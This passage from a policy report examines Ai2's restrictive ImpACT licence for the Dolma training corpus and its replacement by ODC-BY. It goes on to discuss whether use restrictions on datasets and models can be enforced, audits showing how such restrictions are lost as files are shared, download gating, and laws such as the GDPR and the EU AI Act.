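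So the reply works well for propaganda and for monitoring in major languages. It is weaker for scarce languages and personal records, where additions accumulate because each new source contains text that the others lack or exposes different people. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise developers of open-weight models to check periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release. A corpus builder could do the same by measuring how much each new version adds to everything now available and how much it adds to Common Crawl alone. If the first figure is small and the second is large, the new version adds little by itself, but the releases together have added a lot.

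## What did Ai2's restrictive licence for Dolma forbid, and why was it dropped?

When Ai2 released Dolma for free on 18 August 2023, users had to accept Ai2's own licence, which forbade certain uses and set conditions on sharing anything made from the corpus. On 15 April 2024, Ai2 replaced it with ODC-BY, which requires only attribution. Press coverage described the first licence as a ban on surveillance and disinformation. The legal text was much narrower on surveillance, and its terms on disinformation banned some harmless uses and allowed some harmful ones.

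### Licensing by risk

The licence belonged to a family called ImpACT, named after four of Ai2's values: impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency. Jen Dumas, the institute's general counsel, led the project. In *The AI2 ImpACT License Project*, Dumas, Nam and colleagues credit the idea to Alvaro Herrasti, a researcher who pitched a "software license for the common good" at an Ai2 hackathon in 2022. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act might take years to have any effect, whereas a licence creates obligations at once.

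Other developers had already tried this. Responsible-AI licences (RAILs) allow free use and sharing except for listed harmful purposes, and the language model BLOOM came with one. Ai2's innovation was to set the terms by how much harm a release could do, whether it was a dataset or a model. A collection of public web text and a collection of health records are both datasets, but the second could do far more damage. For each release, a group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists estimated the likelihood and impact of six kinds of harm:

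- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- a model revealing or inferring private or dangerous information
- a model producing false or misleading information
- malicious uses such as fraud and cyberattacks
- people trusting a conversational system too much
- automation that widens social inequality

The group weighed this score alongside other considerations, such as how novel the release was, and classed it as low, medium or high risk. Ai2's plain-language summary of the licences explains what each class allowed:

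| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the release and make derivatives for yourself | yes | yes | yes |
| Share the original | yes | no | no |
| Share derivatives | yes | yes | no |
| File an impact report on derivatives | yes | yes | not applicable |
| Obey the list of forbidden uses | yes | yes | yes |

Ai2 put Dolma in the medium-risk class. Dumas and colleagues don't give its score, and they postponed guidance on how to do such assessments. Their categories come from research on the risks of language models, so they suit models better than corpora. Private information, for example, counts as a risk when a model outputs or infers it. The scheme doesn't obviously cover someone who downloads the files and searches them for a name.

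### What users agreed to

Version 1.0 of Ai2's medium-risk licence first applied to Dolma. Its text survives in *hongxi*, a proposal by Hugging Face user maike8888 to change Dolma's files, which would have restored the old licence. The main terms in that text match Ai2's summary and the data sheet.

To get Dolma, a user filled in a form with their name, organisation, location, email address and intended use, then ticked a box to accept the licence. The form promised automatic access to anyone who completed it, so nobody at Ai2 had to read the answers first. McKay's *Allen Institute Unveils Dolma, Largest Open Training Dataset for Large Language Models*, however, reported that users could download the corpus "once approved".

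Users could not pass on the corpus itself, but they could share a derivative, such as a filtered copy, if they met several conditions. The main one was a flow-down clause, which required them to include Ai2's forbidden uses in the derivative's licence as an enforceable term, and each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next. They also had to credit Ai2, supply a copy of the original licence and state what they had changed. Read literally, these terms allowed someone to share Dolma with a few documents removed, although a clause against circumvention would have given Ai2 grounds to object.

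Before releasing a derivative, the user also had to complete a "Derivative Impact Report" and publish it where anyone could read it without paying or registering. According to Dumas and colleagues, the reports covered intended uses, data sources, funding and energy consumption. Ai2 relied on users to report honestly. To protect those who did, any user who sued another over something in a report immediately lost their licence.

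Ai2 could end the licence if a user seriously broke its terms and didn't fix the breach within 30 days of a written notice. The user then had to delete the corpus and stop using any derivatives. Version 1.0 also made users hand over ownership of any derivative they used or shared in breach of the terms. If the breach involved a forbidden use, Ai2 could publish a notice naming the violator. Dumas and colleagues expected enforcement to come mainly from this kind of community pressure, supported by lawsuits, because they knew that licence restrictions on AI are hard to enforce.

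### The forbidden uses

Version 1.0 told users that Ai2 "expects" them not to use its releases for academic cheating. It then prohibited six purposes outright:

1. military weapons, or nuclear weapons and their spread
2. military surveillance, including research and development on it
3. generating or spreading content, in any context, without clearly stating that a machine wrote it
4. real-time biometric identification of people in public places for law enforcement
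5. fully automated decisions with no human involved
6. predictive justice, policing, immigration or asylum work, such as profiling a person's writing to predict that they will commit a crime

The second item covers only military surveillance. The fifth would cover a system that automatically deleted posts or flagged people for arrest, and the sixth covers some police work. Most of the surveillance described earlier falls outside all three. For instance, the state laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is a civilian body that wants to track topics in minority-language posts and warn officials, who would then decide what to do. If Dolma had contained Uyghur text, the licence would probably have allowed the laboratory to use it. The licence would also have allowed a stalker to search the files for a name, or an investigator to link a pseudonymous blog to its author.

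The fourth item has little to do with text and was probably included because Ai2 wrote a single list to cover every kind of release.

The rule on machine-written content requires a label, whether or not the content is true. It would have covered the covert campaigns described earlier, had they used a model bound by this licence, because the people running a fake American news site can't admit that a machine wrote its articles. But a propagandist could have published a labelled false story without breaking the rule, while a shop that used such a model to write accurate product descriptions would have broken it by leaving them unlabelled. The rule could also have hindered research. The Grover team asked paid raters to judge machine-written news, and a similar study with a model bound by this licence would have had to tell the raters which articles were machine-written or risk a breach.

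Dumas and colleagues partly explain these choices. They started from the bans listed in earlier responsible-AI licences and asked which ones the law already covered and which were too vague to enforce. Checking for a label is much easier than proving that someone meant to deceive.

Ai2 itself caused some of the confusion. In announcing the corpus, Soldaini gave "military surveillance or generating disinformation" as examples of prohibited uses, which is correct on the first and loose on the second. McKay described the licence as prohibiting "military applications, surveillance or generating disinformation". Separating "military" from "surveillance" turned a ban on military surveillance into a ban on all surveillance. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks* wrongly described the impact reports as part of the process of receiving the licence. Users had to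 provide a report only when they released something of their own.

Ai2 revised the licences on 8 January 2024. Version 2.0 of the low-risk licence (Ai2, 2024) and of the high-risk licence (Ai2, 2024) list the same forbidden uses, and the medium-risk licence presumably changed in the same way. Only the item on automated decisions differs from Version 1.0. Version 2.0 allowed such decisions if the user took precautions that met industry best practice, and it gave "spreading misinformation" as an example of what those precautions should prevent, the only mention of misinformation in the list. The revision also made clear that people who had downloaded something earlier were still bound by the version they had accepted, so two users of the same release could have different obligations.

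### Is a model trained on Dolma a derivative?

Most people download a pretraining corpus to train a model, so it matters whether the restrictions also apply to the model. Ai2's summary makes clear that they do, since its examples of a data derivative include "a model trained on some or all of our data" and any application that contains such a model.

The legal text is much less clear. It defines data derivatives as modifications of the data, plus derivative works that count as "copyrighted works under U.S. copyright laws". A derivative work adapts an earlier work, as a translation or a film of a novel does. A filtered copy of Dolma is plainly a modification, but whether a trained model, which is a file of numbers, adapts its training text in the legal sense is open to dispute. Ai2's position is weaker still because, as compiler, it owns at most the arrangement of the documents, and it would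 be hard to show that a model adapts that arrangement.

Suppose a university trains a model on Dolma for research and publishes it, and an army intelligence unit downloads the model to monitor civilians. If the summary is right, the university had to include Ai2's restrictions in the model's licence, and the army unit is breaking them. If the narrower reading is right, the university did not have to submit an impact report and could publish the model on any terms, so the army unit would not have agreed to Ai2's restrictions.

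The choice of definition matters less if the army unit downloads Dolma and trains the model itself. The licence also prohibited training a model on the corpus for a forbidden purpose, so the unit would be in breach whether or not the model counts as a derivative. The restrictions were therefore clearest for the first user and uncertain for later users, even though the flow-down clause was meant to cover them.

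Ai2 told readers of the summary to refer to the full legal text when making decisions, so the legal text's narrower wording probably prevails. Ai2 could have removed the discrepancy when it revised the licences in January 2024, but both Version 2.0 texts kept the copyright definition.

### Complaints about the licence

Soon after the release, some critics argued that Dolma's licence had too many clauses for the dataset to count as open source, as The Decoder reported in *AI2 releases Dolma, the largest open-source dataset for LLMs*. They were right under the usual definitions, which don't allow open-source licences to exclude particular purposes.

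Another complaint concerned Ai2's right to impose the terms. In *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc*, a discussion on Dolma's Hugging Face page, the user hac541309 pointed out that Wikipedia's licence requires people who adapt its text to share the result on the same terms. Project Gutenberg's books are out of copyright, so anybody may copy them. The user asked how Ai2 could release either under a licence that forbade redistribution.

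Another passage in the discussion called this copyright infringement and cited the American law against fraudulent copyright notices. That accusation went too far, since the law requires fraudulent intent, but the underlying question was fair. Ai2 could reply that it was licensing only the collection, but the ImpACT text doesn't draw that distinction. ODC-BY does, stating that it covers the database and not the individual contents. The restrictions were also easy to avoid for much of the corpus. According to the data sheet for *Dolma*, C4 and the collection behind the academic papers were already available under ODC-BY, and the Wikipedia and Gutenberg texts were free to download from their own sites.

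### The switch to ODC-BY

Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains the change. Researchers had been using Dolma in ways the institute hadn't expected, such as predicting which data closed models might have learned from, training multilingual models, and testing training methods that need less computing. After feedback from these users, Ai2 concluded that such work needed "a more flexible license". Ai2 also noted that it had already released several other datasets under ODC-BY.

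None of those three uses was on the forbidden list. The trouble probably came from the conditions on sharing, though Ai2 didn't name the clauses that users had complained about. Someone who published a multilingual mix containing part of Dolma would have had to attach Ai2's restrictions to it. If the mix also included a dataset under ODC-BY, which forbids adding restrictions to that dataset, the two licences would have conflicted.

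Ai2 made a different argument about its OLMo models, which it released without use restrictions. *OLMo* (2024) argues in its ethics statement that comparable models were already available on very permissive terms, so a stricter licence "would not remove the overall risk in the field". This marginal-risk argument applies at least as well to Dolma. A revised version of the *Dolma* paper lists several open corpora, including FineWeb, that other groups released while the paper was under review. By then, anyone who disliked Ai2's terms could use another corpus. But Ai2 did not give this as a reason for changing Dolma's licence.

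The change still marked a shift in emphasis. The first version of the *Dolma* paper, from early 2024, listed licences and access controls among the ways to reduce the corpus's risks, and included a promise to revisit its choices as the legal and ethical landscape changed. It also listed minimising harm to individuals as one of four design goals. In the revised version, the fourth goal is to make the adjustments needed to "preserve openness", and filtering out personal details is one of those adjustments. These differences may exist only because the revision is shorter, so they are weak evidence of a change in priorities.

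The corpus had also changed by then. The version that Ai2 classed as medium risk in August 2023 held no social media. Version 1.6, from January 2024, and Version 1.7, released alongside the licence change, each included 377 million documents from Reddit. Forum posts are more personal than most web pages, so there was a case for reassessing the risk, but Ai2's announcement doesn't mention a new assessment.

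This episode doesn't show whether the restrictions did any good. There are no reports that Ai2 named a violator, ended anybody's licence or went to court during those eight months, and nobody has measured misuse of Dolma before or after the change. Someone planning to misuse the corpus might have read the terms and given up, or typed a false name into the form. The three uses that Ai2 described came from researchers who had no reason to hide their work. Ai2 collected a statement of intended use from everyone who filled in the form, but didn't say in its announcement how many people did so or what they wrote.

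### What ODC-BY changed

Under ODC-BY, anyone may copy, change and share Dolma for any purpose if they credit it. People who had downloaded it under the old terms didn't need to download it again, and those who had made derivatives could keep the ImpACT restrictions or drop them.

Ai2's explanation is again simpler than the legal text. Ai2 said in its announcement that a derivative must credit Dolma but needn't carry ODC-BY itself. The licence allows this for a "produced work", meaning something made from the contents, such as text or images, but anyone who shares a modified copy of the database must use ODC-BY. Ai2 is unlikely to pursue anybody for following its own advice, but a careful company might prefer to follow the licence.

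The change is also hard to reverse. ImpACT Version 1.0 was revocable, but under ODC-BY the licensor promises not to end the rights of anyone who follows its terms. Ai2 could release Dolma under a stricter licence, but that would not cancel the permission it has already given.

People who wanted fully open AI welcomed the move. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a forum thread of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, a contributor judged that Ai2's OLMo models now probably met the organisation's definition of open-source AI. Ai2 also chose ODC-BY for the training data of its next model, *OLMoE* (2024), and Dolma's page still lists that licence. Users also had to accept the medium-risk agreement before downloading at least one model on Hugging Face. Most model developers do not restrict use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient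 for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive licences on 61.4% of the top 500 open models and custom licences with use policies on 17.8%.

### The guidelines that remained

Ai2 did not give up on telling people how to behave. Ai2's *Responsible use guidelines* (2024), last updated that June, apply to its models, datasets and applications, and they list far more unacceptable uses than the ImpACT licence did. The table compares the two on the uses that matter most here:

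| Use | ImpACT medium-risk licence, Version 1.0 | Guidelines of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Military surveillance | forbidden | not listed |
| Police profiling of people's writing to predict crime | forbidden | forbidden if no human is involved in the decision, or if the profile rests on protected characteristics |
| Civilian monitoring of public opinion, with officials making the decisions | not listed | not listed, unless it profiles people by characteristics such as ethnicity |
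| Finding out who runs a pseudonymous account | not listed | doxing (publishing someone's private details) forbidden |
| Posting machine-written text without a label | forbidden | forbidden |
| Harmful false claims about public figures, labelled as machine-written | not listed | forbidden |
| Scientific research | no general exemption | exempt from the whole list |

On paper, the guidelines do more against disinformation. They forbid political manipulation, automated posting on social media and one person using many fake identities. They also forbid inferring someone's ethnicity from their writing, which a system for monitoring minorities might well do. They no longer explicitly ban military weapons or military surveillance, but Ai2 describes its list as illustrative and reserves the right to act on other harms.

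It is doubtful how far the guidelines bind anyone who uses Dolma. They don't apply retroactively, so someone who downloaded the corpus in May 2024 can ignore later changes. Anyone who downloads it now receives a licence that allows every use and includes a clause making it the entire agreement about rights in the database. Someone who gets Dolma from a third party receives the same ODC-BY permission directly from Ai2, and may never see the guidelines. The only penalty in the guidelines is losing access to Ai2's tools, which would not remove copies of the corpus that people had already downloaded.

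## Can a licence on data bind the people it is meant to stop?

No court ever tested Dolma's restrictive licence, and the same seems to be true of every other licence that forbids harmful uses of AI. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that companies had suspended some accounts over such terms but had never sued for damages or an injunction. The best evidence therefore comes from cases about scraped websites, databases and software, and from audits of what happens to licences as people share files.

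In a hypothetical case, an exiled blogger writes at the bottom of every page that nobody may use the site to monitor people. Common Crawl archives the pages. A builder filters the archive into a corpus and adds its own ban on surveillance, and a university publishes a smaller version. A company trains a model on that version, and a contractor puts the model into a product that sorts social media posts for the police.

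### The blogger's ban

Only the blogger in this chain owns the text, but a notice at the foot of a page makes a weak contract. In 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit distinguished binding terms, which people accept by clicking, from terms merely posted on a site. Common Crawl's software doesn't click on anything or log in. In January 2024 a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against the data company Bright Data because Bright Data had scraped public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in.

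Copyright gives the blogger a stronger claim, but it protects wording, not facts. It doesn't stop a police system from recording that the author of a post attended a march. Storing the post copies its wording, but the law may allow that. EU law lets anyone copy text for automated analysis if they have lawful access to it and the owner has not reserved that right. For online text, the reservation must be machine-readable, and a sentence in a footer may not qualify.

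Research organisations in the EU may copy text for scientific research even if the owner objects, and a contract can't take this right away. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied this exception to LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets of image links and captions, although LAION had copied from a photo agency whose website terms forbade automated copying. An appeals court upheld the result in December 2025. Baack and colleagues note that Japan also permits training on copyrighted text under certain conditions, while American law is less settled.

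In the United States the main exception is fair use. A federal court ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected a fair use defence by ROSS Intelligence, which had used a competitor's case summaries to train its legal search tool. The blogger is unlikely to win on either ruling, since the posts were public and the police product doesn't compete with a blog.

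The notice would probably disappear at the next step, because corpus builders delete text that repeats across a site, such as a line at the foot of every page. Restrictions get lost even when builders look for them. The Stack v2, a corpus of computer code, is supposed to contain only code with a permissive licence or no licence. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) found that even the corpus's smaller version contains hundreds of thousands of files from projects with restrictive licences. Programmers copy code from one project to another, which makes its origin hard to trace.

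The blogger would do better to block the crawler through robots.txt. That would keep the posts out of future crawls, but also out of an archive that might preserve them.

### The corpus builder's ban

The builder could try to base its own ban on copyright in the collection. American law protects a collection only if someone chose or arranged its contents with a little creativity. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a telephone directory did not qualify. Henderson and Lemley argue that taking everything a crawler can reach isn't creative either, and that any protection would cover only deliberate filtering choices. Someone who took pages from the corpus and made a different selection would probably not infringe the builder's copyright.

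The EU's separate database right is based on investment and doesn't require creativity, but only makers based in the EU can claim it. The French company Pleias could therefore try to claim it for Common Corpus, while Ai2, which is in Seattle, could not claim it for Dolma.

That leaves contract. Courts normally enforce terms that users accept through a tick-box form like Ai2's. But a builder would face another obstacle in the United States, called pre-emption: federal copyright law overrides claims under state law, including contract claims, that amount to copyright under another name. Courts disagree about how far this goes. Henderson and Lemley discuss three cases that come close to the corpus builder's position, because in each the party enforcing the terms did not own the underlying material:

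| Case | What the terms tried to prevent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, Seventh Circuit, 1996 | commercial use of a telephone database | the court enforced the terms |
| *ML Genius v. Google*, Second Circuit, 2022 | copying of song lyrics that fans had transcribed on the Genius website | copyright law overrode the claim |
| *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, federal district court in California, 2024 | scraping and selling of public posts on X | copyright law overrode the claims |

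*ProCD* is the most encouraging case for a releaser, because the court enforced a term limiting what a buyer could do with a collection of facts that copyright did not protect. The judge in the X case took the opposite view, objecting that X was using terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people to create a "private copyright system" over posts it did not own. But he thought that copyright law would not override state privacy laws, since they have a different purpose.

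Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful use to be more enforceable than bans on competition or copying. A ban on deceiving voters limits the purpose of a use, and many courts will enforce a contract that adds something copyright doesn't cover. Henderson and Lemley still regard the outcome as uncertain.

By their reasoning, the ban on military surveillance in Ai2's old licence had a fair chance of surviving in court. But the rule against passing on the corpus, which Ai2 needed to keep track of who had the files, looks much more like the terms that failed in *ML Genius*.

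Winning might also achieve little. The court in the X case held that the company couldn't show that scraping had injured it, since it didn't own the posts. A builder who gives a corpus away would have similar trouble proving a loss. American anti-hacking law wouldn't help either, because in 2021 the Supreme Court held that misusing information you were allowed to access doesn't violate it.

Corpus builders may not want to win a lawsuit enforcing their licences. They scrape websites whose owners are increasingly adding terms against AI training, and a ruling that such terms bind everyone could cut off their supply of text. Henderson and Lemley make this point about AI companies, and it applies at least as strongly to corpus builders, whose whole product is scraped text.

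### When the corpus changes hands

A contract binds only the people who accepted it. If the university accepted the builder's terms and then published its smaller copy without those terms, the builder could complain to the university, but the company that downloaded the copy never agreed to them. A flow-down clause like Ai2's doesn't solve this, because it depends on every earlier recipient complying.

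Open-source software licences can bind strangers because copyright backs them. Anyone who copies the program needs the owner's permission, which can come with conditions. An American appeals court accepted this in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008. The corpus builder owns too little of the text to do the same, and Henderson and Lemley think most companies that release model weights are in a similar position. A training process calculates the weights, so the model may have no human author in the legal sense. The model is also unlikely to count as an adaptation of its training data, because it would have to be substantially similar to a particular original.

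Ai2's own models show how quickly a restriction on data can be lost. Ai2 released its first OLMo models in February 2024 under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, while Dolma was still under its restrictive licence. Ai2 could do this because a licensor isn't bound by its own licence. From then on, anyone could download a model trained on Dolma without agreeing to a ban on surveillance.

Audits of public datasets and models suggest that restrictions usually disappear without any such decision. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the licences of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets back to their authors. About 70% had no specified licence on the sites that listed them. They also report that 66% of Hugging Face's labels fell in a different category from the author's licence, but that figure includes missing labels as well as wrong ones.

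The detailed counts cover 432 datasets that their creators had limited to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed 122 of these (28%) as open to commercial use and 217 (50%) with no licence, so only 93 carried any restriction on the site. A common cause of the mismatch was that contributors copied the licence of the accompanying code, which is often more permissive than the data's. These are small tuning datasets whose licences restrict commercial use, so the figures may not carry over to a web corpus whose licence forbids surveillance.

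In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed licences further, through 232,270 chains running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model and then to an application on GitHub. They grouped the licences that forbid harmful uses, such as the responsible-AI licences and Meta's licence for Llama. Models kept a licence from this group 55.8% of the time when the dataset had one, and applications kept one 4.2% of the time when the model had one. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence of this kind. Of the 321 applications that use StarCoder and declare a licence, 314 dropped StarCoder's.

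Copyleft licences, which require anyone who shares a modified version to use the same licence, showed the reverse pattern. Models kept them 0.9% of the time and applications 39.0% of the time. Jewitt and colleagues attribute this to decades of software that checks program code for copyleft terms. No comparable tools exist for bans on use.

The same team's earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found even lower survival at the last step, 0.4%. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, permissive terms replaced restrictive ones.

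Both audits compare labels, and a missing label isn't always a breach. An application's licence usually covers its own code, while the model may be a separate download with its terms still attached. A developer can also include the model's terms in a file that the audit doesn't count. The figures are therefore better evidence of what the next person is likely to see than of breaches. In the running example, a police officer who opened the product would almost certainly see no ban.

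Other studies find the same pattern among models built from other models:

- Google's Gemma models come with use restrictions, and *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) reports that half of the models derived directly from them have no licence information.
- When a derived model does list a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Neither contains any restriction on use.
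- Even licences that ask for very little rarely travel with the files. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 3.5% of datasets and 4.2% of models labelled as permissive included the full licence text.

### How common are these licences?

Many developers have adopted use restrictions, although it is doubtful that these can be enforced. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of licensed models on Hugging Face with a responsible-AI licence rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24%, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator released under such a licence, accounts for much of the rise.

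A follow-up by McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, found behavioural-use clauses on 12.1% of licensed models and open-source licences on 61.5%. The number of models with behavioural-use clauses had grown to roughly 79,000, which the follow-up describes as growing adoption, but their share of licensed models had halved. The share also depends on which licences are counted. The 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues found licences written specifically for machine learning on 19.0% of licensed models and 9.2% of licensed datasets.

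Some prominent developers have moved between licences that restrict use and licences that don't. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model and then released R1 under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion's developers switched to an open-source licence and later went back. McDuff and colleagues attribute this partly to uncertainty about clauses that no court has tested.

They also run a website that generates custom licences of this kind. People used it to make 308 licences in 14 months, and clauses against disinformation were among the most popular. The site covers models, source code and applications, but has no option for datasets.

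### Catching a breach

These legal arguments matter only if someone notices a breach. McDuff and colleagues (2025) call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". Open-source projects rely on automated scanners, manual code reviews and community reports to catch breaches. A scanner can find a licensed component inside a program, but it can't tell whether the program is sorting customer complaints or watching dissidents. Software built with the blogger's posts would run on a police server, where no outsider could scan it.

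A builder who suspected a particular model would have to prove that its developer used the corpus. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data. The builder could test whether the model completes passages from the corpus word for word, as researchers have done with state propaganda. But Dolma and FineWeb both include text from Common Crawl, so a model that reproduced the blogger's posts might have learned them from either corpus or from Common Crawl itself.

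A corpus builder could plant made-up passages that exist nowhere else, then test whether a model had learned them. The passages would have to survive the next user's filters, and the builder would need access to the model. This could therefore catch a company that sells access to its model, but not a security service that keeps its model private.

Even when a breach is public, the licensor may be unable to do anything about it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built ChatBIT on an early Llama model. The tool was meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Reuters also described a paper on using Llama for "intelligence policing", in which the model processed large amounts of data to help police make decisions.

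Meta's terms forbade military use and espionage. The company said any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but it had no way to take back a model that anyone could download. Suing would have done little, because foreign states are largely immune from lawsuits in American courts, and a Chinese court was unlikely to enforce an American company's ban against the Chinese army. Meta was in a stronger position than a corpus builder would be, because it had trained the model itself and users of the official download had to accept its terms.

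A few days later, Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. They needed an exception because they were following the licence, which the Chinese researchers had ignored.

### Norms, reputations and takedowns

Supporters of these licences don't claim that a clause will stop an army. In their 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues share Ai2's view that licences can fill the gap until legislation catches up. They also point out that a developer may know about a weakness that no general law would cover. For example, a translation system with a high error rate is harmless for reading holiday reviews but dangerous for medical records, and its developer is well placed to say so.

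In interviews with four researchers who had released projects under licences that restrict use, one described being torn between wanting to share the work openly and worrying about how people would use it. Small teams can't afford to have a lawyer write custom terms, so without a ready-made licence they may have to choose between releasing with no restrictions and not releasing at all. If use restrictions persuade a few of these teams to publish, the licences do some good even if nobody enforces them.

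A licence can plausibly deter companies with something to lose. Henderson and Lemley accept that a corporate user may obey doubtful terms to avoid a long lawsuit, even one it would probably win, and they cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. A lawsuit can also close a company before it is decided. Jewitt and colleagues recount in their 2025 audit that ROSS Intelligence closed under the strain of its legal defence, years before the courts finished with the case. A vendor that sells monitoring software to banks or European police forces has lawyers who read licences, and might drop a corpus that forbids surveillance, though it would then probably use another one.

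A licence, as a private contract, can also forbid disinformation and hate speech, much of which the First Amendment prevents Congress from banning.

The argument that licences help with takedowns is weaker. A breach gives a hosting site a clear reason to remove a model or a filtered corpus, but the site can also do this under its own rules. Hugging Face, for example, disabled access to GPT-4chan, a model tuned on racist forum posts, even though the open model it was built on had no use restrictions.

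Terms that mostly affect people who try to follow them also have a downside. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users from deliberately removing the model's safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research, though safety researchers often need to remove them. Henderson and Lemley worry that such terms discourage this work without hindering anyone malicious, and give policymakers a false sense of security.

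Baack and colleagues advise dataset releasers to provide terms of use only if they have a clear way to enforce them, and not to add restrictions to public domain works. This is sensible, and it nearly rules out a ban on surveillance uses for a web corpus that anyone can download, because the releaser doesn't own the text, doesn't know who has copies and can't see how they use them. Terms make more sense for a smaller collection that can't be found elsewhere and whose recipients sign individually, such as recordings that a community has agreed to share.

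### Laws that apply without a licence

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures restrict harmful uses directly. A law applies whether or not the user has seen a licence, and regardless of which corpus the text came from.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to binding someone who searches a corpus for named people. It covers personal data even if it is already public, and it applies to organisations outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people inside it. Anyone who compiles files on people needs a legal basis, and stricter rules apply to data that reveals political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Those stricter rules would help the blogger less, because they have an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves.

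Regulators also have trouble enforcing the law against companies abroad. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for building a face recognition database from photos on the web. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the decision was unlawful. Even if unpaid, the fine makes it hard for Clearview to win customers in Europe, which a corpus licence could not do.

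Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to create or expand face recognition databases like Clearview's by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. The ban doesn't cover text, so anyone challenging an equivalent database of people's posts would have to use the GDPR.

The Act has a disinformation rule much like the one in Ai2's old licence. Anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose the use of AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Unlike Ai2's rule, it applies whatever corpus the model was trained on, and it doesn't cover ordinary product descriptions.

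Neither law covers everyone the blogger has reason to fear. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, which might include a stalker searching a corpus at home, although stalking is a crime in many countries. EU police forces are subject to separate data protection rules. National security falls outside both the GDPR and the AI Act, so if a European intelligence service searched the corpus for dissidents, only its own country's law would restrain it.

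## Can releasers limit access, remove content or withdraw a corpus?

Licences and laws govern how people use files they already have. A releaser can also choose who may download a corpus, delete text before publishing it, or take it down later. These measures don't require going to court, but they all become less effective once someone outside has a copy.

### Forms and approvals

Gating means making users identify themselves, accept terms or get approval before they can download the data. It does little unless someone reviews the applications. Ai2's old form for Dolma promised automatic access, so a false name would have been enough. Human reviewers could do better, but not for a popular dataset. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.2 million downloads of DataComp, a family of image datasets, including half a million in October 2024. Even if most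 of those were repeat downloads, there would still be too many users to vet.

Reviewers would also struggle to recognise applicants who might misuse a corpus. For example, the laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that wants to monitor Uyghur and Tibetan posts could truthfully apply as a university group working on neglected languages.

Gates work better for small collections that exist nowhere else. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a set of 24,453 biology documents as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Researchers have to apply for access to it on Hugging Face. Its makers spent more than $200,000 on it and the related datasets and tests, so it would be expensive to replace for someone they turned away, whereas someone turned away from Dolma could download FineWeb. Baack and colleagues mention builders who added gates because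 the people in the data asked for them. These datasets tend to be small and personal, such as recordings of living singers, and a gate can protect the people in them from surveillance.

Other releasers share data only on request. Ai2 invited anyone who wanted Dolma's raw inputs to write to the corpus's builders, though most of that material was also on public sites. Releasers can question people who write to them, but they can't control what recipients do with the data. An approved user can pass the files to a colleague, post a filtered version or publish a model trained on them.

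After that, the gate is mainly useful for contacting people who have downloaded the corpus. In *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, Arvind Narayanan points out that creators have retracted prominent datasets with no way to tell the people who had downloaded them. A releaser with users' working email addresses could at least ask them to delete a page.

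Gating does almost nothing against disinformation. The campaigns described earlier ran on finished models, and their operators never needed to apply for a corpus.

### Directions instead of text

Some builders do not distribute the data. Google originally released C4 as code, and TensorFlow's catalogue still directs users to build the corpus themselves from Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that running the scripts cost thousands of dollars and describes this as an obstacle to reproducible science. Its researchers hosted the finished text and set up a public search page, so people could look up a name without downloading the corpus. Ai2's copy on Hugging Face includes 305 gigabytes of English and 14 terabytes of other languages.

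Google's barrier therefore lasted only until one group paid to get past it. Google had also dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms. Ai2 also offers a version of its copy without that filter, which is about 30 million documents larger. Anyone who has the recipe can remove a filter in the same way. Even a description may be enough to rebuild a corpus, as two students did with OpenAI's WebText.

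The German non-profit LAION publishes captions and the web addresses of images, and users download the images themselves. DataComp's builders did the same. This helps protect privacy because if someone deletes a photo, later users get a dead link. It would help less with text from Common Crawl, which has already archived the pages. If Ai2 had published Dolma as a list of addresses, anyone could have used the list to fetch a deleted blog post from the archive. Ai2 could have told users to visit only the live sites, but their copies of the corpus would then have differed slightly, and a determined user would have ignored the instruction.

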